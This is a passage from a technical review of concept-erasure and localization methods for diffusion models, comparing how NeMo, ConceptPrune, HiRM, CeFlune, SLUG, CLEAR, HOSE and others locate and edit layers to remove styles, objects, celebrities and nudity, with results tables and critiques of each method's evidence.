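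The researchers then ran both methods on each of the 100 inputs and compared the selected weights. For feed-forward pruning, the overlap between two selections was below 60% in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 80% except in the first layer, where it was about 60%. But NeMo often selects nothing in the later layers, and Kowalczuk and colleagues count two empty selections as perfect agreement. For both methods, selections for the same picture overlapped about as much as selections for different pictures.

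The two 2024 methods also select different parts of the model. NeMo finds neurons in only four of the seven layers it searches, mostly in the first, while feed-forward pruning selects weights throughout. This difference is weaker evidence because NeMo searches cross-attention layers and the pruning method searches feed-forward layers, so they could never select the same weights. Both might interrupt the same process at different points.

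An overlap of 50% or 60% isn't low, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by only about half a percent. But the overlap for the same picture should be compared with the overlap for different pictures. Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues also found a high overlap between different pictures, and took it as a sign that memorized pictures share one location. Kowalczuk and colleagues found no more overlap for the same picture than for different ones, which suggests that the method doesn't find weights specific to any picture. The two findings are compatible, since a set of weights that helps with copying in general would produce both.

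Kowalczuk and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that memorization isn't local at all. Their evidence shows that these two methods fail to find a fixed location, but another method might still find one. The inputs they used are also not ordinary captions, and the network might process unusual inputs differently. Fine-tuning all the U-Net's weights against many different inputs worked better, reducing the share of recoverable pictures in version 1.4 to 2%. They didn't report the same training on a small set of located weights, so this result doesn't show that every layer had to change.

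### From single pictures to styles and objects

Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish removing a memorized picture from erasing a concept. A model that has lost one memorized photograph of a car should still be able to draw cars, whereas erasing cars should affect every picture of one. The model also learns memorized pictures and concepts differently. Researchers attribute memorization mainly to pictures that occur many times in the training data and to very specific captions. A concept such as Van Gogh's style comes from many different pictures, and the model can apply it to subjects he never painted.

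A style could therefore be less localized than a memorized picture. NeMo's results for template memorization suggest this, since the median number of neurons rose from four to 21, and about a third of these captions needed 50 or more. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that more neurons are involved because the pictures vary more, and pictures in one painter's style vary far more than those produced by a template. But a style could also be easier to locate, because the model can reuse the same weights for every picture in that style, and the experiments on memorized pictures can't show which possibility is right.

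The finding that pruning can hide something without removing it does seem to apply to objects and nudity. Nguyen and colleagues tested their edited models with P4D, an automated attack that searches for prompts to bring a concept back. The table gives its success rate:

| Method | Nudity | Church | Parachute | Tench (a fish) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 76% | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| CAD-Erase | 69% | 40% | 46% | 18% |
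| UCE | 83% | 50% | 42% | 10% |

Nguyen and colleagues see CAD-Erase's results as further support for locality because it resisted attacks better than ConceptPrune. But attacks for nudity still succeeded 69% of the time, so the model retained much of what the edit was meant to remove. UCE, which doesn't use pruning, was also vulnerable, so a successful attack doesn't prove that the method located the concept incorrectly.

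Repeating the overlap comparison would test locality for styles more directly. An experimenter could select weights for Van Gogh using several different sets of prompts, do the same for Monet, and compare the selections. If two Van Gogh selections overlapped no more than a Van Gogh selection and a Monet selection did, the method would be finding weights for paintings in general, and removing them would damage both styles.

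## Fine-tuning only the located blocks

In fine-tuning, an experimenter chooses a part of the model, freezes the rest and uses gradient descent to find new values for the weights in that part. These values can be nonzero, whereas pruning can only set weights to zero. The chosen part can also contain nonlinear steps, while a closed-form edit only works where a layer's output is a matrix times a vector. The training loss can depend on the model's final prediction instead of the output of a single layer.

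Several concept-erasure methods from 2025 and 2026 use localization to choose which part of the model to train. Some intervene in the model to find that part. Others only measure which parts are active or sensitive when the prompt names the concept, which takes less compute but gives a weaker reason for editing those parts.

### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for six kinds of concept in PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks). They took the names of 1,108 painters from WikiArt and had GPT-4o list the other concepts.

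| Category | Concepts | Example | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | Van Gogh | a painting |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | Batman | a character |
| Sensitive content | 50 | a naked woman | a person |
| Celebrities | 30 | Taylor Swift | a person |
| Landmarks | 20 | the Eiffel Tower | a place |
| Animals | 40 | a panther | an animal |

Each prompt has a neutral version that keeps the scene. For example, "the Batman walking through a desert" becomes "a character walking through a desert". The celebrity prompts contain the person's name, so they are a better guide to erasing real people than LocoGen's prompts about office-holders.

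To rank the blocks, the researchers measured how much the words that name the concept add to the picture in each one. An attention layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads. The contribution of word $j$ to image position $i$ is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{O} \Big\|_2$$

Here $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^{h}_{j}$ is the word's value vector, and $W^{h}_{O}$ is the matrix that turns the head's result into part of the layer's output. The formula gives the length of the vector that the word adds at that position, so a word with a high attention weight can still have a low score. With a single head, a word with a weight of 0.5 and a projected value of length 0.1 adds only 0.05, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a projected value of length 2 adds 0.2.

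The researchers averaged this score over all image positions, prompts and random seeds, then kept the $K$ blocks with the highest averages. One ordinary run of the model scores every block, whereas prompt swapping requires generating a new image for each set of layers tested.

The score measures how much a word adds to a block but not what it adds, so "Gogh" could contribute strongly without contributing brushwork. The score also doesn't subtract the contribution of a neutral word, so a block where every word has a large influence will rank high for every concept, even if it has no special role in any of them.

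### Checking the ranking by swapping prompts

Zarei and colleagues tested the ranking by generating pictures from the original prompts while giving the top $K$ blocks the neutral version of each prompt. In PixArt-α, this only requires changing the input to the cross-attention layers. In FLUX, they copied the text vectors from a separate run on the neutral prompt into the chosen blocks.

To check whether the concept was gone, they computed the CLIP score and asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the concept was visible. For styles, they relied on CSD, a measure of stylistic similarity, because the other two measures are less reliable there.

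They also compared the ranking with an exhaustive search in PixArt-α. They swapped the prompt in every window of six neighbouring blocks, including windows that wrapped around from the last block to the first, for a total of 28. The best window lowered the CLIP score for style from 0.2255 to 0.2023, and the six top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.2061. Style similarity fell from 0.8481 to 0.7669 with the best window and to 0.7781 with the top-ranked blocks.

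The ranking achieved about 85% of the best window's effect with about a twenty-eighth of the compute, which is a good result for a score that involves no intervention. But the ranking could include any six blocks, while the search was limited to adjacent ones, so a perfect ranking would have done at least as well as the best window. The researchers don't report the average drop over all windows, which would show how much of the effect an arbitrary choice of six blocks produces.

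The check is less clear for FLUX. Copying neutral text vectors into a block also changes the text vectors it outputs, which the next block takes as input. Unless the experimenter restores the original vectors before the next block, the change spreads to later blocks. The procedure Zarei and colleagues describe has no such step, so a swap in two FLUX blocks may affect much more of the network.

### Where the six kinds of concept are

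The three models differ in how widely knowledge is spread across their blocks. In SANA, the top-ranked blocks for different concepts mostly fall in a narrow part of the network. In PixArt-α they are more scattered, although some blocks repeatedly rank high. The researchers show the positions as heat maps without listing block numbers. Each map counts how often a block ranked in the top 40% (four of SANA's ten blocks and about 23 of FLUX's 57), so it shows which blocks recur but not how few would be enough.

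To find out how few blocks are enough, they increased $K$ step by step. In FLUX, swapping the prompt made copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities disappear much sooner than animals as $K$ grew. For characters, two blocks were enough to lower the CLIP score noticeably. This pattern did not appear consistently in the other models.

They conclude that FLUX stores knowledge of animals across more blocks than knowledge of celebrities, but the measure may exaggerate the difference. A slight change to a face is enough to stop it looking like Taylor Swift, while a panther changed as slightly is still recognizable as a panther. Celebrities could disappear sooner even if the model stored both kinds of concept in the same way.

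The number of blocks involved also varies by painter. In PixArt-α, swapping the prompt in four blocks removed the style of about 80% of the painters, but Picasso typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12. In LocoGen's results for Stable Diffusion, by contrast, the example prompts for Van Gogh and Monet led to the same small window of layers.

The researchers grouped the painters by how many blocks their styles needed and prompted GPT-4o to assess whether the groups matched known features of their art. According to its response, abstract, simple styles needed fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. The example pictures fit this pattern, but a language model can easily produce a theme for a list of names. The test would be fairer if people rated the paintings for detail without knowing how many blocks each style needed.

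The method ranks the blocks but doesn't determine $K$, the number of blocks to edit. Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $K$ still requires prompt swapping and an outside measure such as CSD.

### Training five of 28 blocks

For erasure, they combined the ranking with the training objective of Concept Ablation. The model first draws a picture $x$ from a neutral prompt, such as "a river flowing through a forest, a painting". Training then adds noise $\epsilon$ to the picture and has the model predict that noise from the prompt with the artist's name, $c^*$:

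$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t)\big\|^2$$

This teaches the model to treat the artist's name as a description of an ordinary painting. Zarei and colleagues applied this method to the 30 painters PixArt-α imitates best. They fine-tuned the whole model in one version and only the five top-ranked blocks for each painter in the other. They did not try to erase celebrities, so they have no erasure test to match their localization results for real people.

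After 200 training steps, both versions had removed the styles about equally well. The localized version better preserved other styles and matched the neutral prompts more closely. It also had a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the overall statistics of two sets of pictures differ. Training the localized version was 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

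The time saved is small considering that 23 of the 28 blocks were frozen. This is probably because each training step still runs the picture through the whole model and passes gradients back to the earliest trained block. Freezing a block mainly saves the memory and computation for updating its own weights.

Training may also need fewer blocks than swapping. Five blocks are enough for most painters in the swapping test but too few for Van Gogh. A swap only keeps the artist's name out of the chosen blocks, so the other blocks still receive it and can add some of his style. Trained blocks can learn to cancel what the others add. If they do, training can work on blocks that don't store the whole style.

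The better retention is harder to attribute to the ranking, because training any five blocks leaves less room for unwanted changes than training 28. The comparison supports training a small part of the model, but it has no control with five randomly chosen blocks.

### HiRM: training an early block towards a late target

HiRM trains only the first block of the CLIP text encoder. Lee and colleagues write that this choice was motivated by the earlier finding, from causal tracing, of a single causal state in the encoder.

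Their first attempt put the training target in the same block. For prompts about nudity, they trained the block to move its feed-forward layer's output towards random vectors. On 931 prompts with sexual content, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.75%. But the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187, leaving the model nearly useless.

They explain the damage with earlier research on text encoders, which found that early layers hold a loose collection of partial features and only the later layers combine them into complete meanings. A feature that contributes to nudity at this stage probably also contributes to many harmless pictures. HiRM therefore moves the target to the last block, while still changing only the weights of the first:

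$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\| h_t^{(L)} - s\,\hat{r}_t \big\|^2$$

Here $h_t^{(L)}$ is the vector for token $t$ in the last block, $T$ is the number of tokens, $\hat{r}_t$ is a random direction and $s$ sets the strength. The gradient passes back through the 11 frozen blocks, so the first block learns whatever change produces the desired result in the last block.

A second version replaces the random directions with the vectors for a broader concept. Nudity has no obvious broader concept, so Lee and colleagues construct a target. They take the difference between the vectors for prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment" as the direction of nudity, then subtract it from the vectors for a nude prompt.

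To test the choice of target, they trained the first block towards random vectors at different depths. The table numbers blocks from 1 and gives the percentage of pictures with nudity, then the CLIP score multiplied by 100. The unedited model produced nudity in 24.8% of pictures and had a CLIP score of 31.0 on this scale.

| Block with the target | Target in the attention output | Target in the feed-forward output |
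|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 0.75% / 18.7 |
| 2 | 3.65% / 25.8 | 0.32% / 18.7 |
| 3 | 1.72% / 27.2 | 0.86% / 18.0 |
| 4 | 3.76% / 27.5 | 2.26% / 22.8 |
| 10 | 4.40% / 30.1 | 11.60% / 30.0 |
| 11 | 3.54% / 29.5 | 4.83% / 29.6 |
| 12 | 2.47% / 30.1 | 13.10% / 30.0 |

The retention results in both columns support the researchers' preference for late targets. Their conclusion that early targets erase more holds only for feed-forward targets. With targets in the attention output, the last block erased more than the second or fourth, though the differences are small. Repeating the training for the last block with other random seeds gave results between 2.0% and 3.3%.

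The test covers only nudity and ordinary captions. Every run trains the first block, so the results show where to put the target when training that block, but not whether it is the best one to train.

The late target brings little benefit over DiffQuickFix on styles and objects. On the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, the better version of HiRM removed styles from 96.2% of pictures and kept 92.7% of other styles recognizable. For objects, the figures were 96.2% and 97.8%. All four are within about two points of DiffQuickFix's results. HiRM's advantage is mainly in erasing nudity.

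Because HiRM changes only the text encoder, it can be combined with an eraser that trains the denoiser. Lee and colleagues tested this in FLUX with a set of adversarial prompts. After erasure with ESD, the prompts produced nudity in 41.1% of cases, and adding HiRM's encoder reduced this to 12.6%. With EraseAnything, a method designed for FLUX, the rate fell from 29.5% to 3.2%. The CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed in either case. Editing two parts of a model can evidently suppress a concept in cases where editing one part does not.

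### Concept Acupuncturist: choosing one block by its features

*Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to choose a block. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognize. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers expect features to separate concepts more cleanly than neurons do.

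They used four existing autoencoders for SDXL-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. Each autoencoder analyses what one block adds to the picture. Earlier research had associated the four blocks with overall composition (`down.2.1`), low-level meaning (`mid.0`), structural details (`up.0.0`), and colour and style (`up.0.1`). `down.2.1` and `up.0.1` contain LocoGen's layers for objects and style.

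The selection uses 50 prompts per concept. The score of feature $f$ is

$$S_f = p_f - q_f$$

where $p_f$ is the feature's share of its block's total activation, averaged over prompts with the concept, and $q_f$ is the same share for prompts without it. If a feature accounts for 6% of a block's total activation on church prompts and 1% on other prompts, its score is 0.05. The method selects the block that contains the highest-scoring feature, along with every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high.

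This rule favours a block where one feature captures most of the concept. If another block spread the concept over ten features, each would score low, even if that block had a larger effect on the picture. This is a risk because concepts differ in how neatly they divide into features. Suppressing one feature in `down.2.1` removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches did not remove them.

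To turn the features into a training target, Xiahou and colleagues record the selected block's inputs and outputs, multiply the strongest feature by a negative number between −5 and −9, and change the others in proportion to their scores. A factor of −8 turns an activation of 2 into −16, well past the 0 that would remove the feature. They then fine-tune the block's weights to produce the altered output for prompts with the concept and the original output for other prompts.

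The block can train on these recorded pairs without running the rest of the model. This took 670 seconds, compared with 1,250 seconds when training started from the prompts. Freezing most of PixArt-α's blocks saved much less time. Users can run the finished model without an autoencoder.

The researchers tested nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. The table gives the average share of pictures in which a classifier no longer detected the concept, with the FID in brackets. Here the FID compares pictures of other concepts before and after the edit. SAEUron also uses sparse autoencoders, but it suppresses features during generation and leaves the weights unchanged.

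| Model | UCE | ConceptPrune | SAEUron | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, one step | 41.5% (21.2) | 38.8% (27.3) | 43.7% (27.9) | 80.0% (29.8) |
| SDXL-Turbo, four steps | 31.7% (25.0) | 45.0% (37.4) | 22.9% (27.8) | 69.1% (30.5) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.0% (96.7) | 77.9% (197.3) | 42.1% (47.4) | 89.2% (43.4) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 66.2% (65.1) | 51.3% (81.1) | 97.4% (266.8) | 95.4% (82.3) |

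Concept Acupuncturist erased the most in three of the four settings, and in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it erased nearly as much as SAEUron while doing far less damage. Parachutes were the hardest concept in SDXL-Turbo, where it removed them from only about 46% of pictures. The one-step average for Van Gogh needs careful interpretation, because the classifier failed to detect his style in 57.7% of the unedited model's pictures.

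Because localization assigned nudity and Van Gogh's style to different blocks, the researchers could erase both concepts by inserting the two trained blocks into one model, without further training. Erasure remained as strong as in the separate edits (98.4% and 92.8%), although the FID rose. Churches and parachutes shared a block, so they had to be erased one after the other, and the erasure rate for churches fell from 80% to 64%.

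In Stable Diffusion XL, each candidate block is a group of ten cross-attention layers, along with their self-attention and feed-forward layers, whereas LocoEdit changes only the key and value matrices of three to five layers. Xiahou and colleagues compare their method mainly with other erasure methods, so the results don't show how much the choice among the four blocks contributes.

### CeFlune: comparing a prompt with no prompt

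Neuroscientists find the brain regions involved in a task by scanning people during the task and at rest, then looking for regions whose activity differs. Li, Liu and colleagues adapted this procedure for their method CeFlune in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026). The prompt "parachute" serves as the task and an empty prompt as rest. They compare activity in the model's linear modules, each consisting of one weight matrix and any bias added to its output.

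At every denoising step, CeFlune computes a number from the module's output and subtracts the same number for its input. The number is nearly equal to

$$\frac{\sum_n |h_n|}{\|h\|_2}$$

where $h_n$ are the entries of the activation tensor $h$. Doubling every activation leaves this ratio unchanged. It measures how evenly the activity is spread over the entries and not how strong it is.

The result for each module is a curve over the denoising steps, averaged over 60 random seeds. CeFlune then computes the rank correlation between the module's curves for "parachute" and for the empty prompt. It selects the module for training if the correlation is not statistically significant at the 5% level. If this yields fewer than two modules, CeFlune adds those with a significant negative correlation.

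This rule can miss a module that responds strongly to the concept. Suppose a module's values over four steps are 1, 2, 3 and 4 without a prompt and 10, 20, 30 and 40 with "parachute". The order is the same, so the rank correlation is perfect and the rule doesn't select the module. The rule can also select a module that reacts to any prompt, because it compares "parachute" with no prompt. Comparing "parachute" with a neutral prompt, as Zarei and colleagues do in their swaps, would better test whether a module is specific to parachutes.

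CeFlune then trains the weights and biases of the selected modules for 600 steps. Its main target reverses the guidance towards the concept, as in ESD. Other terms limit changes unrelated to the concept and pull each selected module's response to the prompt towards its original response to empty text.

For parachutes in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method selected six modules with 11.2 million parameters, about 1% of the model. After 36 minutes of training, the classifier no longer detected a parachute in any picture. But the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 25.75 to 19.58, by far the largest drop among the six concepts that Li and colleagues tested on this model. A small edit can still do a lot of damage to other outputs if they depend on the same weights.

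When Van Gogh's style was erased, CeFlune preserved the styles of five other painters better than ESD according to a classifier, but worse according to the CLIP score. The classifier failed to recognize these painters in 6.2% of pictures before the edit, 22.8% after CeFlune and 37.0% after ESD. The CLIP score fell from 31.5 to 24.9 with CeFlune and to 29.1 with ESD.

### Selecting by gradient

SalUn and RAZOR use gradients to choose what to train. A gradient measures how much the training loss would change if a weight moved slightly. SalUn trains only the weights that most affect the loss. RAZOR ranks the modules of the text encoder using gradients for both the concepts to erase and the concepts to keep.

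A large gradient shows that changing a weight would affect the loss quickly, which is useful to know before training, but not that the model needs the weight to produce the concept, which a successful intervention would show. Selecting weights by gradient can also include much of the model. In Li and colleagues' parachute test, SalUn changed about 430 million weights, 40% of the total.

Their averages over nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects allow a comparison with CeFlune. "Erased" is the share of pictures in which a detector did not find the concept. STEREO, an eraser designed to resist attacks, has no localization step and trains the same 816 million weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 as ESD does.

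| Method | Erased, SD 1.4 | CLIP score, SD 1.4 | Erased, SD 3 | CLIP score, SD 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 14.2% | 25.75 | 31.4% | 25.37 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.57 | 96.8% | 24.83 |
| STEREO | 96.3% | 24.74 | not tested | not tested |
| SalUn | 86.7% | 25.50 | 92.8% | 25.82 |
| ESD | 86.0% | 24.99 | 95.8% | 21.36 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 25.65 | 35.1% | 25.36 |
| HiRM | not tested | not tested | 35.2% | 25.33 |
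| RAZOR | not tested | not tested | 34.1% | 25.37 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, CeFlune and STEREO are nearly equal on both measures, although CeFlune trains a small located set of weights and STEREO trains a large fixed set. CeFlune resisted attacks somewhat better, with the concept coming back in 23.7% of attempts, averaged over five attacks, compared with 28.1% for STEREO. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the difference may not be due to the choice of weights.

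HiRM and RAZOR had almost no effect in Stable Diffusion 3. HiRM probably failed because the model also encodes the prompt with T5, which HiRM leaves unchanged. The same problem limited DiffQuickFix in FLUX. However, UCE had equally little effect, and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to this architecture, so some of these failures may come from applying a method to a model it was not designed for.

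## Comparing located layers with fixed, random and all-layer choices

We can't tell from the near-tie between CeFlune and STEREO whether locating the weights helped, because the two methods also train in different ways. Testing this requires using the same eraser throughout and changing only which layers it edits.

### What a fair comparison requires

The number of trained weights should stay the same too, unlike in the test that compared five located blocks of PixArt-α with all 28. Randomly chosen layers would serve as a control, ideally in several sets, since a single set could include a good layer by luck. The experimenter should also test several kinds of concept, because a layer that works for painters may fail for nudity, and should measure retention as well as erasure.

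Strength is harder to control. Every eraser has a setting that determines how far the edit goes, such as the number of training steps, and the same setting can have a large effect in one layer and a small effect in another. Suppose an experimenter compares two sets of layers, A and B:

| Layers | Strength | Concept erased | Other concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 70% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 95% |
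| B | 2 | 90% | 85% |

At a strength of 2, B erases as much of the concept as A does at a strength of 1, with half the damage. The first two rows compare the sets only at a strength of 1, where A looks better, so the experimenter has to tune the strength for each set and then compare retention at equal erasure.

*MACE* (2024) provides a real example, although it compares matrices instead of layers. It erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training small add-on weights for the cross-attention keys, the values or both. Training only the keys for 50 steps left a recognition accuracy of 12.7% on the erased celebrities and 80.5% on the others. Training only the values gave about the same result after five steps, and after ten, accuracy had fallen to 10.5% on the erased celebrities and 77.8% on the others. If the values alone had also been trained for 50 steps, they would probably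 have looked far more damaging to edit than the keys. Training both together for 50 steps worked best, with an accuracy of 4.3% on the erased celebrities and 84.6% on the others.

### One located layer against a random layer and all layers

Cai, Tan and Asif's comparison in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (2024) comes closest to these requirements. Their method, SLUG, changes one layer with a single gradient step. They tested the choice of layer on CLIP itself, by making it unable to match photographs of a person with that person's name.

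SLUG computes two scores for each layer $l$:

$$\text{importance}(l) = \frac{\|\nabla_{l}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment}(l) = \cos\big(\nabla_{l}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}},\ \nabla_{l}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_l$ are the layer's weights, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss for separating the person's pictures from their name, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss for matching other pictures and captions. High importance means a step would have a large effect relative to the layer's weights. Low alignment means the step would interfere little with other knowledge. The candidates are the layers that no other layer beats on both scores. A binary search then finds a suitable step size.

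The table gives the results for five people. The second column shows how often CLIP still recognized the erased person. The last two columns show CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet (a standard set of labelled photographs) and on a set of celebrity photographs.

| Layers changed | Erased person | ImageNet | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| The layer SLUG selects | 0% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
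| One random layer | 0% | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| One layer, by importance alone | 0% | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| One layer, by alignment alone | 0% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| All candidate layers | 0% | 59.9% | 51.6% |
| All layers | 0% | 59.7% | 53.7% |

Editing the selected layer worked far better than editing a random one. Its advantage over editing all layers was negligible on ImageNet and 4.6 points on celebrities, which suggests that localization helps most with concepts close to the erased one. Editing a random layer did much worse on ImageNet than editing all layers, so restricting an edit to one layer isn't enough to protect other knowledge. Choosing by importance alone was worse than choosing at random on both measures of retention.

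These results cover only people and measure how CLIP classifies photographs, not the images a generator produces. In Stable Diffusion, Cai and colleagues apply SLUG to the CLIP text encoder. On the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, it removed styles from 86.3% of pictures and kept other styles recognizable in 84.6%. For objects, the figures were 75.4% and 77.5%. DiffQuickFix, which edits the same text encoder layer for every concept, scored higher on all four measures in Lee and colleagues' test. The two methods compute their edits differently, but the result is no evidence that a new search for each concept is worthwhile.

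### Learning the depth for each concept

*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies text-to-video models. Its method, CLEAR, selects one block of the T5 text encoder for each concept and subtracts part of that block's output during generation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it isn't erasure in the strict sense, but it raises the same problem of choosing the depth at which to intervene.

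CLEAR looks for the block where the concept is most separable from everything else. The training prompts come in pairs, such as a description of a stunt performer with a parachute and the same description without it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the block's activations as features, and each feature $i$ receives a weight:

$$m_i = 1 - \frac{f_i^{\text{neg}}}{\max_k f_k^{\text{neg}}}$$

The term $f_i^{\text{neg}}$ is the feature's activity on the prompts without a parachute. Multiplying each feature's activity by $m_i$ and adding up the results gives the concept-specific activity, $S_{\text{spe}}$. Using $1 - m_i$ instead gives the shared activity, $S_{\text{uni}}$. The search tries to minimize

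$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log\left(1 + \frac{S_{\text{uni}}}{S_{\text{spe}}}\right)$$

so it prefers blocks where most of the activity is in features that are quiet when the prompt has no parachute.

This weighting can give weak features a high weight even when they aren't specific to the concept. Suppose the most active feature has an activity of 10 on the prompts without a parachute, and another feature has an activity of 1 on prompts with or without one. The second feature gets a weight of 0.9, although the parachute doesn't affect it.

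Separability is also correlational. It measures how activations vary with the prompt, so a block could represent parachutes distinctly even if the model didn't need that information to draw them.

Gradient descent can't choose directly between blocks 6 and 7, because there is nothing in between. CLEAR therefore uses a Gumbel-Softmax search, which starts with a mixture of all the blocks and gradually narrows it to one. Each block $k$ has a learned preference $\alpha_k$, and its share of the mixture is

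$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log \alpha_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The random numbers $g_k$ give blocks with lower preferences a chance to be tried. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.1 during training. If $\log \alpha_k + g_k$ is 1.0 for one block and 0.5 for the other, their shares are 62% and 38% at the start but 99.3% and 0.7% at the end. Training alternates between updating the autoencoder and updating the preferences, and takes about two hours per concept on one H100 graphics processor.

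Xie and colleagues compared the selected block with two alternatives for three concepts in the Wan2.2-5B model. One was the block chosen by the same search without the separability term. Without that term, the search favours blocks that the autoencoder reconstructs well. The other was the best block found by manually testing every fourth block. The table gives the block number and the share of video frames in which a classifier still detected the concept.

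| Concept | Unedited | CLEAR | Without separability | Manual search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer dog | 23.6% | block 2, 4.8% | block 15, 14.0% | block 12, 0.0% |
| Parachute | 89.6% | block 6, 18.4% | block 13, 27.0% | block 8, 15.8% |
| Nudity | 67.3% | block 18, 10.9% | block 14, 9.4% | block 16, 4.2% |

No experiment tested one fixed block on every concept. The search without separability comes closest, since it always ended up in blocks 13 to 15. Compared with those blocks, CLEAR's choices left the two objects in about nine percentage points fewer frames, but left slightly more nudity. The manual search found a block that erased more in all three cases, but for nudity its image quality score was lower, at 0.56 compared with 0.68 for CLEAR's choice.

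For nudity, they also tested every second block from 2 to 22. The share of frames with nudity ranged from 1.5% to 32.9% across these blocks. A separate test of strength at block 18 suggests that this range has an explanation other than depth. In the table below, a higher match means the video fits its prompt better, although removing nudity that the prompt asks for probably lowers the match somewhat.

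| Block | Strength | Frames with nudity | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 67.3% | 0.231 |
| 18 | 8 | 28.4% | 0.194 |
| 18 | 10 | 11.1% | 0.175 |
| 18 | 12 | 3.2% | 0.093 |
| 6 | as in the sweep | 1.9% | 0.102 |
| 12 | as in the sweep | 4.6% | 0.110 |

Changing the strength at a single block moves the results across most of the range that the sweep found between blocks, so much of the apparent effect of depth may come from strength. At a strength of 12, block 6, which CLEAR did not select, also removed more nudity than block 18 and matched the prompt slightly better. This difference may not be reliable, since block 18 left nudity in 32.9% of frames in the sweep, three times the rate in the main test.

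Late blocks also score best on a simpler measure of separability. Xie and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each block to tell prompts with nudity from prompts without it. The error rate fell from 4.5% in the first block to 0.4% in blocks 20 and 21. Yet high separability went with weaker erasure of nudity in the sweep, where editing the three latest blocks tested (18, 20 and 22) left the most nudity but kept the images closest to the prompt.

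They also tried editing two blocks at once. Adding the second-ranked block raised the share of frames with nudity from 11.1% to 30.1%, and they attribute this increase to interference between the two edits. The test may be unfair to the second block because the shared autoencoder had adapted to the first by the end of training.

### Editing every layer, but not equally

A method can also edit the same layers for every concept but vary the strength of the edit from layer to layer. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a closed-form edit of all 16 cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To protect other concepts, it collects the text vectors of ordinary captions, computes the directions in which these vectors are largest, and restricts the edit to the remaining directions.

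Edits are limited to directions along which the captions' relative size is below a threshold. Suppose the relative sizes along four directions are 1, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.001. A threshold of 0.05 allows edits along the last two, and a threshold of 0.2 allows edits along the last three. A higher threshold therefore allows a more thorough edit but protects fewer directions.

To decide how to vary the threshold, Wei and colleagues injected the same amount of random noise into one cross-attention layer at a time and measured how much the final latent changed. Noise in early layers changed it more than noise in later ones, which they explain by the number of later computations that can amplify an error. They formed three groups, with layers numbered from 0 here:

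| Group | Layers | Threshold for nudity and violence | Threshold for styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0–4 and 12–15 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Deep | 6–11 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The last four layers hardly responded to noise, so by that test they could have tolerated the strongest edit. Wei and colleagues still gave them the strictest threshold to avoid large changes close to the output. They then tuned the threshold values by hand. The noise test is therefore only a loose guide to the final settings.

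The deep group contains the layers that LocoGen located for objects and style in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same layout. A method that does not locate particular concepts therefore makes its strongest edits in roughly the same layers.

They erased nudity and violence together and counted exposed body parts in pictures from risky prompts. They measured the CLIP score and FID on ordinary captions:

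| Thresholds | Exposed body parts | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 560 | 26.38 | 32.57 |
| 0.05 in every layer | 178 | 26.20 | 31.26 |
| 0.2 in every layer | 54 | 25.25 | 40.28 |
| Three groups | 116 | 26.12 | 34.87 |
| A separate threshold for each layer | 139 | 26.18 | 34.82 |

The three groups erase an amount exactly halfway between the two uniform settings, but their CLIP score and FID are better than the halfway values of 25.73 and 35.77. This is modest evidence for grading the edit by depth, though a single threshold between 0.05 and 0.2, which the comparison doesn't include, might do as well. The study also lists versions of HOSE without the grouping, but their numbers are identical to those of two other methods, UCE and SPEED, so they don't isolate the effect of grouping.

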